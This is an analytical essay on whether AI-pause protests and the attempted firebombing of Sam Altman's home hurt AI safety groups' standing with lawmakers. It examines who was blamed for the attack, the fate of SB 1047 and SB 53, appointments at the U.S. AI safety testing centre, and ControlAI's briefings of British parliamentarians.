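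It is harder to say whether the groups pushed him towards violence or held him back. In a podcast interview, he said people needed to exhaust all peaceful means before considering violence, according to *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, a RealClearMarkets opinion piece by Wes Martin. He may have stayed peaceful for as long as he thought campaigning could work, or he may have learned from other campaigners that time was running out. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

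Forums about AI risk also attract people who are already frightened, so the man's presence on one is weak evidence that it caused his fear. Martin says that reading AI critics such as Yudkowsky turned him from a "curious internet nerd" into a "crusader". Neither Martin nor Goldman says he attended a march.

The case exposes a weakness of protest groups that inside groups mostly don't share. PauseAI wants mass public support, so it lets strangers join. A research organisation hires perhaps 20 people after interviews, so a violent stranger can't easily post 34 messages among its staff. Goldman's article about the attack described PauseAI and Stop AI as "facing questions" because the suspect had used their forums.

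### Who got the blame

Two days after the attack, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote on X that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* quotes the post. Wright quotes another, in which Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'", misquoting the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

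Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, blamed ideas about AI, telling the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such thoughts "do have consequences". According to Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, he divided people in the interview into those who expect AI to bring abundance and doomers with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". That division leaves no obvious place for someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also wants it tested for safety.

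San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI but did not say whose. Altman used "incendiary" to describe a critical New Yorker profile of him published a few days before the attack. He also admitted that fear of AI was justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Weiss-Blatt was the one who named the protest groups. She told Goldman that Elmore was "never advocating violence" but was "raising the stakes about doom", and insisted that the beliefs and actions of groups like PauseAI and Stop AI can radicalise people. Martin's piece followed her and went further. He wrote about "the AI doomers" as though they were a single organisation with a plan, saying they had begun to attack technology companies' offices and throw Molotov cocktails at chief executives. He cited gunfire near Altman's home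 two days after the firebombing as further evidence, although police released the first suspects and it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

| Who | What they blamed | Protest group named | Insider or company named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan | "Doomers" and their predictions | None | Yudkowsky and Soares, through their book |
| Lehane | Dark ideas about AI and humanity | None | None |
| Jenkins | Incendiary rhetoric | None | None |
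| Altman | Words and narratives, including a profile of him | None | None |
| Weiss-Blatt | Talk of imminent extinction, and protest groups | PauseAI, Stop AI | Yudkowsky |
| Martin | Apocalyptic talk, and protest groups | PauseAI, Stop AI | Yudkowsky; Anthropic's Amodei, but without calling him responsible |
| Ward, for the defence | A mental health crisis | None | None |

Krishnan and Jenkins are the only public officials in the table. In the remarks reporters quoted, neither mentioned a march, a hunger strike or a blockade.

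### Whom the word "doomers" covered

Krishnan's posts come closest to proving the spillover that insiders feared. While in office, he blamed "doomers" as a group for one man's alleged crime, and that group plainly included insiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which carried the Washington Post's report, explained the term as "an influential tech community that researches and issues warnings" about superintelligent AI, a description that fits think tanks much better than street protesters.

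The charge was also far worse than his earlier ones. In October 2025 he had called AI safety organisations out of touch. A congressman can safely meet people who are out of touch, but he has to think harder about meeting people whom the White House has accused of helping to incite an attempted murder, whatever he privately thinks of the accusation. When Andreessen wrote in 2023 that believers in AI risk were calling for violence, he could cite only a magazine article about airstrikes. After the attack, people making the same claim could cite a suspect and a manifesto.

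Whether protesters contributed to any of this is another matter. Krishnan reached for a book, and its authors are insiders rather than protest organisers. If PauseAI and Stop AI had never existed, he would still have had that book, the manifesto's warning of extinction and a low opinion of safety organisations. To put invented numbers on it, suppose he had a 90 per cent chance of blaming doomers with the two groups in the news, and an 80 per cent chance without them. If the groups never made him less likely to do so, they would account for about 11 per cent of the cases in which he did:

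(0.90 − 0.80) / 0.90 ≈ 0.11

If PauseAI's forum turned Moreno-Gama violent, the figure should be far lower than 80 per cent, because without the forum there would have been no attack and so no blame. The size of the spillover therefore depends mostly on what made him violent, which a trial may not settle either.

On Krishnan's account, insiders harmed the protesters rather than the reverse. Elmore had to answer for the firebombing, although Yudkowsky and Soares had written the book. She was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke, and she told Goldman she felt "really smeared". Sizemore said some members of Stop AI were anxious about becoming too closely associated with the attack.

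It is also hard to blame only safety groups for predicting extinction. X users replied to Krishnan that AI executives had made similar predictions. Gizmodo quotes Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Martin noticed that the suspect's manifesto borrowed Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If frightening forecasts incite violence, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also been inciting it, and their audiences are much larger than PauseAI's. By using the word "doomers", Krishnan could condemn the forecasts and avoid criticizing the companies whose leaders also made them.

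### Other sources of anger

Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, thought that the people blaming doomers had overlooked a much broader hostility to AI. In a March poll, 26 per cent of American voters viewed AI positively and 46 per cent negatively. People were angry about jobs, electricity bills, water and AI's use in war. Wright saw no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments had influenced the attacker more than the sense that rich men such as Greg Brockman, who funds Leading the Future, were keeping such arguments from a fair hearing. He admitted he was speculating, and he held neither Yudkowsky nor Brockman morally responsible.

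Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre in his district. The shooter left a note reading "No data centers". A Princeton group that tracks political violence counted at least six cases within a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policies or data centres.

These cases may matter more to officials than the one in San Francisco, because the victims were people like them. A councillor who has been threatened over a data centre may become wary of anyone who campaigns against AI, including a researcher with no opinion on data centres. That would also be a spillover, but from a movement that neither the inside groups nor PauseAI started.

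### How the inside groups kept their distance

On the day of the attack, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the discussion of AI. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, called the attack horrifying and said it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he conceded that some people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so the community had to work continually to prevent radicalisation.

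Both men distanced themselves from violence, but in the remarks that reporters quoted, neither distanced himself from PauseAI. Aguirre would have struggled to do so convincingly, because his institute is PauseAI's largest funder. In the Austrian climate experiment, a moderate group gained from radicals only when it publicly separated itself from them. An inside group that funds a protest group can't credibly claim that separation, even if it condemns the violence.

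Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to Lehane's remarks. He posted on X that it was bad for public debate to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'" and suggest that they should not voice their concerns. He thought the company should earn trust by being honest about risks and supporting public oversight. Duffy reports this post in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*. When she asked OpenAI for comment, it referred her to a second post, in which Wolfe wrote that he had since read Lehane's full remarks and had a higher opinion of them. He believed Lehane had been clear that there were "objective, legitimate reasons to have questions" about AI.

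Wolfe changed his mind about Lehane, but the second post, as Duffy reports it, does not retract his objection to lumping critics together. OpenAI had an obvious interest in circulating the milder post. Still, the disagreement suggests that the blame did not spread automatically, since a colleague of Altman's, with more reason than most to be angry, went out of his way to distinguish critics of AI from a violent few.

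Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force. He advised engaging with the campaigners because people can turn to violence when their concerns go unheard, as he says the Luddites did in nineteenth-century England.

### McAdam's more hopeful view

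Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, thought the attack might help the peaceful majority. He told Duffy that it is "not unusual" for such a movement to produce a radical flank, and that radical outbursts have historically raised the credibility of moderates. He said the movement was "gaining visibility and leverage" even while people criticised its fringe.

His view deserves respect, but he gave it within days of the attack and based it on other movements. He was also talking about leverage over AI companies, which he thought would have to think seriously about how to respond. A company that fears for its executives' safety may become politer to moderate critics, while a senator may become less willing to meet them. Nobody knows whether the small benefit that Simpson and colleagues found for moderates would hold in a case of attempted murder.

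Duffy's own article offers some support for McAdam. It begins by describing how "mainstream" AI safety groups hurried to distance themselves from the attack, then quotes statements from two of them, PauseAI and Stop AI. Six months earlier, a reporter probably would not have called either group mainstream, especially Stop AI, whose members were then on trial. People who block doors looked moderate compared with a man with a firebomb. If this is a positive radical flank effect, it benefited the protesters, and it is unclear whether it also helped the lobbyists.

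PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was less hopeful than McAdam and told Duffy he worried that further attacks could make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad. Elmore expected the problem to fade as people learned more about AI and could no longer "paint [all of us] with one brush".

The firebombing's effect on inside groups is hard to isolate because, in the same week, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. An attack on a single known day should otherwise be a better test of these predictions than three years of scattered marches. If it hurt inside groups, their meetings with officials should have dropped in the following weeks. But Mythos gave officials a new reason to call in safety researchers, which could have offset any reluctance to meet them after the firebombing.

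### Ridicule of a lawful march

Critics also attacked protesters who had broken no law. On 17 September 2026, Stop the AI Race marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and then City Hall to demand that San Francisco declare an emergency over AI. Leslie Eastman of the conservative website Legal Insurrection called it a "manufactured" panic. Hot Air, another conservative site, posted an extract under the title *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026).

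Eastman compared the marchers' warnings to earlier bouts of "mass hysteria" that she blamed on the left and its allies in the media. She also suspected that someone was directing the marchers, because their careful message and custom T-shirts "smack of something other than a grassroots movement". This is weak evidence, since any group can order T-shirts, but the accusation lets critics of the donors dismiss the marchers as part of the same operation.

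The extract names no donor or inside group. It also doesn't mention the firebombing, though the march started at the headquarters that Moreno-Gama allegedly threatened to burn down and was about extinction, which he had written about. The attack would have been an obvious thing for a hostile writer to hold against the marchers, but five months after it, this writer made fun of them instead.

The mockery may still have done some harm by drawing attention to how small the protest was. Eastman quoted the New York Post, which compared the few dozen marchers with the more than 40,000 people at a technology conference next door that week. An official who reads that comparison may find it harder to believe a lobbyist who says voters are frightened of AI.

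## Bills, appointments and the reasons given for their fate

Insults do an inside group little harm unless it also loses a grant, a post or a bill. Between 2023 and 2026, inside groups and their allies lost some of each, and officials or opponents usually gave a reason. They cited weak evidence, a lack of open competition, the cost to industry or the need for a national rule, and unnamed sources told reporters about donors and ties to Anthropic. None of these reasons involved protests. Some of them are doubtful, however, and several of the losses were only partial.

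### RAND and the House Science Committee

President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. Senior staff at RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded that spring, gave extensive input on the order. It led to a new AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Three days after the signing, NIST told staff of the House Science Committee that it planned to give safety research grants to two outside groups without any apparent competition. A spokeswoman for the committee's chairman described this meeting to Politico for *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, and said lawmakers grew more worried when NIST did not mention the plan at a public session in November or a congressional briefing in December.

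On 14 December, three Republicans and three Democrats on the committee wrote to NIST's director. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that they praised the agency but complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism. They wanted a briefing on how NIST would choose grantees. The letter did not name the two groups, but two anonymous sources told Politico that one was RAND, and a footnote listed a RAND report on biosecurity as an example of work without academic peer review.

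The same two sources gave a second reason, which was that committee members and staff were concerned about RAND's links to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk. The official and private complaints overlap, because a committee that values measurement will dislike a field with no agreed way to measure existential risk. Neither news report mentions protesters. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not decided anything, so RAND could probably no longer count on an uncontested grant.

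The signatories had not turned against AI safety as a cause. Ten weeks later, two of them, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, led a request for an extra $10 million for the institute, and a third, Zoe Lofgren, joined them, according to Office of Representative Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Three others also signed, including Ted Lieu, who doubted the priorities of people who warned of extinction. Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren distrusted the outside researchers but still wanted the government to test AI systems. The episode was a setback for RAND, but an inside group that mainly wanted a well-funded federal testing body had found six supporters.

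### Paul Christiano and Collin Burns

In early 2024 the institute was about to hire Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees had threatened to resign because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. They also objected to his links to longtermism, the view that gives priority to humanity's distant future. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources, and some readers doubted that they worked at NIST. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" to assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive about measuring hypothetical dangers.

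The U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names Christiano as Head of AI Safety. One of VentureBeat's sources had said the appointment came directly from Raimondo, and her support evidently outweighed the staff's objections.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects complaints about the AI safety camp from researchers who work on AI's present harms. They accused it of placing sympathetic people in influential posts, and of poor evidence, social homogeneity, a flawed ideology, conflicts of interest and contempt for other people's expertise. The list is long and often bitter, but street protest is not on it. This is only modest evidence that the researchers did not hold pause protests against anyone, since the protests were still tiny.

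Two years after Christiano's appointment, a safety researcher did lose a post at the same body, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. While he was still completing the paperwork, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the Washington Post's more informative account that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

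Mitchell points to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. That quarrel is enough to explain why an administration would not want an Anthropic alumnus in charge of testing Anthropic's models. The White House might also have wanted Burns out because it was angry with safety advocates. Someone firebombed Sam Altman's home on 10 April, Sriram Krishnan blamed "doomers" two days later, and Burns was out by 23 April. But Mitchell mentions neither the attack nor any protest, although she writes for a conservative site and has no reason to spare activists.

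Christiano kept his post despite a row over his ties to effective altruism, while Burns apparently lost his because of his tie to an AI company. The comparison is imperfect because they served under different presidents. An inside group that wants to place people in this administration has more reason to worry about its candidates' former employers than about PauseAI.

### A testing centre that stopped publishing

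Fall resigned in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director took over on an acting basis. The centre already had a worse problem in June, when Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that it had been told to stop publishing its test results on frontier models. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) is notable because he was sceptical of the AI companies' warnings, and three months later he asked whether the companies were drumming up demand for their own security products.

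In November the centre still had no permanent head and was publishing no research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official attributes the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

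This was a loss for inside groups, many of which had spent years arguing for government tests whose results outsiders could read. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings out of deference to the technology industry. Others thought the centre might gain money and prominence by moving closer to the president, and neither side mentioned protesters.

Safety advocates were also missing from the leadership of the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists its members as Clayton, two other agency heads and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called effective altruism's ideology dangerous. Clayton had rejected a pause a month earlier because other countries would keep developing AI. That objection applies equally to the Future of Life Institute's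 letter and to street protests, and he would presumably have made it even if there had been no protests.

### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the summer before, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on developers. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute that June, he similarly complained, in a statement quoted by Mitchell, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Republicans had campaigned on repealing a Democratic president's order and needed no further reason to do it, and the largest pause protests at the time had drawn a few dozen people.

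Republicans then tried to stop states from writing their own AI laws. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban, Trump signed an order intended to penalise states that enforce AI laws while Congress has passed none, according to The Verge's *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (2026). The order's declared purpose was to replace a patchwork of state rules with one national policy. Its example of a harmful state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which concerns bias, not extinction. Jay Obernolte, who had signed both letters about the AI Safety Institute, defended the administration's position as a matter of who should regulate, with one "lane" for the federal government and another for the states, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics.

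In May 2026 the same administration was considering government review of AI models before their release. This moved federal policy towards something many safety advocates had long wanted, less than a month after the firebombing, when the damage to them should have been greatest. The Verge attributes the shift to Anthropic's Mythos model frightening national security officials, other countries writing their own rules, and Sacks being forced out as AI adviser. None of this helped RAND or Horizon directly, and by October Trump had obtained only a voluntary accord from the companies. But there is little sign here that officials held the firebombing against the idea of testing AI.

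### SB 1047

The inside groups' most painful defeat was over SB 1047, a California bill authored by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which means it promotes the bill and often helps write it. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047 through its lobbying arm, the Action Fund, together with Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, according to an analysis for the California State Senate.

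SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune, and so spared most startups, as Fortune (2024) reports. Staff of a California State Assembly committee called its basic risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. Four prominent technology policy thinkers called the bill "remarkably light-touch" in an open letter that KQED quotes.

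Among the bill's opponents, Google, Meta and OpenAI feared it would hurt innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), and OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on it. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition letter, argued that the state should punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating how companies develop it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, complained to KQED that startups would have to pay lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

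The most damaging opposition came from Democrats. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that the bill relied on safety standards that did not exist yet. She also called it "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Wiener replied that he had not heard her concerns before the letter. A week later, eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Lofgren, repeated her argument to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

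Lofgren's objection closely resembles the one in the letter to NIST eight months before. Both times she thought that people were basing policy on immature science, and when she welcomed Newsom's veto she repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) adds that she believed the matter belonged to the federal government. Her consistency makes it unlikely that a protest changed her mind between the two letters. It also suggests that published tests and measurements, which the AI Safety Institute existed to produce, might have won her over.

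Nathan Calvin, then at the Action Fund, tried to separate the bill from its sponsors' reputation. He told KQED that people didn't have to find killer-robot stories plausible to support it. In a statement released by Wiener's State Senate office, he also claimed that the vast majority of Californians were in favour. Large protests could have lent this claim some support, but there were none to cite in 2024.

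### What Newsom gave as his reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". But he objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while the largest developers would face strict rules even for basic uses. He wanted a law to consider whether a system handled sensitive data, made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk setting.

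This objection fits poorly with the industry's complaint, because covering small models as well as large ones would bring in many of the startups that Ng wanted to protect. NetChoice's coalition had not asked for a broader bill either. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi did not believe at all that Newsom thought the bill too narrow. He considered it more likely that the governor had listened to heavy lobbying and done what suited his own career.

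If thezvi is right, the message is poor evidence of why the bill failed, and it matters less that it doesn't mention protesters, activists or effective altruism. Stop AI blocked OpenAI's entrance in San Francisco that autumn, and the governor could have disliked the blockade without saying so in a formal document. But nothing in the record requires that explanation. Several of the world's richest companies opposed the bill, as did Pelosi and at least seven other members of his party, and a governor with national ambitions would have had reason enough to listen to them.

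### The laws that passed

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Economic Security California Action and Encode, which had sponsored his vetoed bill, sponsored this one too, along with the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. Groups leave such lists for many reasons, and it may have lost favour after the veto or had other work.

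| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside groups among the sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice | Encode, Secure AI Project |
| Main demand on developers | Safeguards against catastrophic harm, with outside audits | Published safety frameworks |
| Anthropic | Cautious support, after amendments | Support |
| Opponents | Google, Meta, OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress; the California Chamber of Commerce unless amended |
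| Result | Vetoed | Became law |

The sponsors made concessions to achieve this success. According to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors and took away the power of cities and counties to regulate frontier models. They also let companies keep risk assessments of their internal models from the public, as long as the companies sent confidential summaries to the state. The Assembly lists AI safety groups, labour organisations and Anthropic among the supporters of the amended bill. An earlier Assembly analysis shows that the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, so some of the concessions may have been aimed at them.

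The Senate voted 37 to 0 for SB 53 on 28 May 2025, and the Assembly 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the California Legislature. The Assembly's vote better measures support for AI safety rules, because Wiener added the duty to publish safety frameworks only after the Senate vote. Newsom signed the bill later that month.

By then Californian legislators had had ample opportunity to notice Stop AI. In February, police had cut the group's chains off OpenAI's doors in Wiener's own city. If disruptive protest badly damaged inside groups' standing in Sacramento, it would be surprising that Encode succeeded with a bill in 2025 after failing in 2024. Protest could still have had a smaller effect, on the concessions. The penalty might have stayed at $10 million if Stop AI hadn't chained the doors, although the companies that stood to pay it had an obvious reason to want it cut anyway.

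New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also passed. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, then ran for Congress with AI safety as part of his record, so he evidently did not think the cause was too disreputable to campaign on. These laws provide little evidence about the effect of the big marches of 2026, because California and New York had both acted before the crowds in London and San Francisco reached the hundreds.

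### Did moderation protect SB 1047?

Some campaigners cite SB 1047 as evidence that inside groups gain nothing by keeping their distance from PauseAI. One argued in 2026 that safety advocates had avoided asking for a pause because they thought a radical demand would alienate potential supporters. In this account, they offered a mild bill instead, with exemptions for small companies and amendments for Anthropic, and the industry fought it as fiercely as if it had been a ban. On this view, if opponents will call any proposal extreme, inside groups may as well help build a mass movement.

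This argument has some merit. Insiders who fear the protesters assume they have a reputation for moderation to lose, but OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz gave them no credit for moderation in 2024. Both companies had money at stake and would have opposed the bill with or without protests. A march can't do much harm to an inside group's standing with people who are already paying lobbyists to defeat the bill. Lofgren's complaint about hypothetical risks also suggests that modest wording doesn't stop people from talking about extinction, since she saw existential risk in a bill about audits and safety plans.

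But the organizations that lobby against a bill rarely decide a close vote, and moderation did help with some of the people who do. Fortune reports that Anthropic became more supportive after Wiener adopted several of its amendments. Even the coalition that asked Newsom for a veto conceded that the bill's supporters had made their changes in good faith. SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature in California, the most populous state, and Newsom agreed that the problem it was meant to solve was real, even though he vetoed it. A bill for an immediate halt to AI development would probably have died in committee.

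One defeat is also weak evidence about moderation in general, because most ambitious bills fail. Suppose that a modest AI bill has a 60 per cent chance of failing if moderation protects it and an 80 per cent chance if it doesn't. These figures are invented. Someone who began with even odds between the two theories should, after seeing SB 1047 fail, put the chance that moderation is useless at only 57 per cent:

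0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57

The success of SB 53, a milder bill, should then pull that down to 40 per cent:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.4

SB 53 can also be interpreted in a way that favours the campaigners. Legislators and companies who had spent 2024 fighting SB 1047 may have found SB 53 easy to accept by comparison. If so, the bolder bill helped the milder one, as a radical flank is supposed to help moderates. The two explanations predict the same votes, and both could be true.

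The larger difficulty is that SB 1047 didn't test insiders' fear that other people's marches will make officials less willing to listen to any request, modest or not. Its backers moderated what they asked for, and its defeat shows that a modest request can still meet fierce opposition. Testing the fear with bills would require two similar proposals from similar sponsors, only one of which legislators associated with protesters. SB 1047 can't serve as either one, since none of its main opponents seems to have tied it to a protest.

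## Access to lawmakers after the protests began

Meetings are a more direct sign of a group's standing than the fate of a bill, because a bill can fail for many reasons, while a meeting needs only one lawmaker or aide to agree. If the protests had made officials wary of AI safety groups, the groups should have started getting fewer replies and invitations early on. Published accounts show no such drop. Both inside groups and protest groups kept meeting lawmakers, and lawmakers signed statements by both. But nearly all these accounts come from the groups themselves, which publicize their successes and need to keep donors' confidence. British MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet, and there is no record of when an office ignores an email.

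In May and June 2023, as PauseAI was starting to protest, one AI safety advocate held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staffers. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes the staffers as surprisingly open-minded about extinction risk, which the advocate had thought they might dismiss as science fiction. It also warns that staffers are supposed to be kind and would never say "I now have a worse impression of AI safety". An inside group could therefore lose an office's respect without finding out. Signatures and introductions to colleagues are better evidence of a group's standing than a friendly meeting, because a lawmaker who is only being polite can avoid giving them.

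### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The fullest record of access comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs lawmakers individually about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It works like an inside group but wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which is close to PauseAI's demand. If the protests had made officials less willing to meet inside groups, ControlAI should have been among the first to lose access.

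*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, reports that one in three of the lawmakers the group met between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 agreed to support a statement on AI. The statement acknowledged a risk of extinction from AI and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. By February 2026 it had more than 100 supporters, according to her follow-up, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by the pseudonymous writer lgonza, gives a total of 125 on 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three people did this work, and they had no contacts in Parliament when they started. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among the supporters, and says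 it has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

These sources all have an interest in ControlAI's success. García Martínez works there, and lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with it and argues that donors should give it more money. But the supporters' names are public, so a wrongly listed lawmaker could object. ControlAI also signed up parliamentarians quickly, with 125 in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a British campaign for a climate and nature bill, signed up 246 in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. A group that parliamentarians were avoiding would be unlikely to recruit them twice as fast as a campaign on a familiar environmental cause.

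Most of these lawmakers signed before the big marches, so their signatures mainly show that small protests had not stopped ControlAI from gaining support in Parliament. The figures for the weeks after the London march of February 2026 are too rough to reveal a modest change, but they don't suggest a collapse. If ControlAI had 100 supporters that month, its gains rose from about seven a month to about eight. If it had 110, a figure Andrea gives without an exact date in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, its gains may have fallen from about eight a month to five.

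García Martínez wrote both accounts to help other campaigners, so she had good reason to mention the protests if lawmakers kept raising them. She describes other objections instead. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Some lawmakers suspected technology executives of exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. One trusted company boards to stop anything dangerous. Others asked how anyone could manage AI when governments had not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet.

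When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything that mentioned extinction. Some of their colleagues did sign. The objection was the closest reaction to the one insiders had feared, but it suggests that the prediction of extinction worried people in Parliament before anyone mentioned a march.

García Martínez's two accounts can't rule out damage among lawmakers she never met. A lawmaker who disliked the protesters might have ignored ControlAI's invitation, and she doesn't say in either account how many did. She advises campaigners to follow up relentlessly because, she says, lawmakers' inboxes are so crowded that they often miss the first email. She is probably right in most cases, but she can't know why a particular office never replied.

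Ministers were much harder to reach than backbenchers. From official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and only about one with ControlAI. At the science ministry, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all non-industry organisations combined had 28. Pause protests can't explain that gap, because it also affected organisations that people wouldn't associate with protests. ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, so the low count doesn't prove that ministers refused to meet it.

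### The letter to Google DeepMind

In August 2025, British lawmakers also signed a letter organised by the protest group PauseAI's British branch, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking promises it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) reports that Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without a safety report and published a six-page summary three weeks later. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asked the company to set dates for publishing its safety reports and to name the outside bodies that tested its models. Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers.

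Nolan counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, but the published list has 63. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, signed and supplied a supporting quotation. The list is weaker evidence of political power, because only 14 of the 63 sat in the House of Commons, and eight of those belonged to the Greens or Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask for support, and an MP may sign a constituent's letter without thinking much about who drafted it.

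The letter had PauseAI's name at the top and cited estimates of a 10 per cent or greater chance that AI would cause human extinction. It did not call for a pause, so signing it did not mean endorsing one. But a politician who found PauseAI embarrassing could have declined to sign without consequence.

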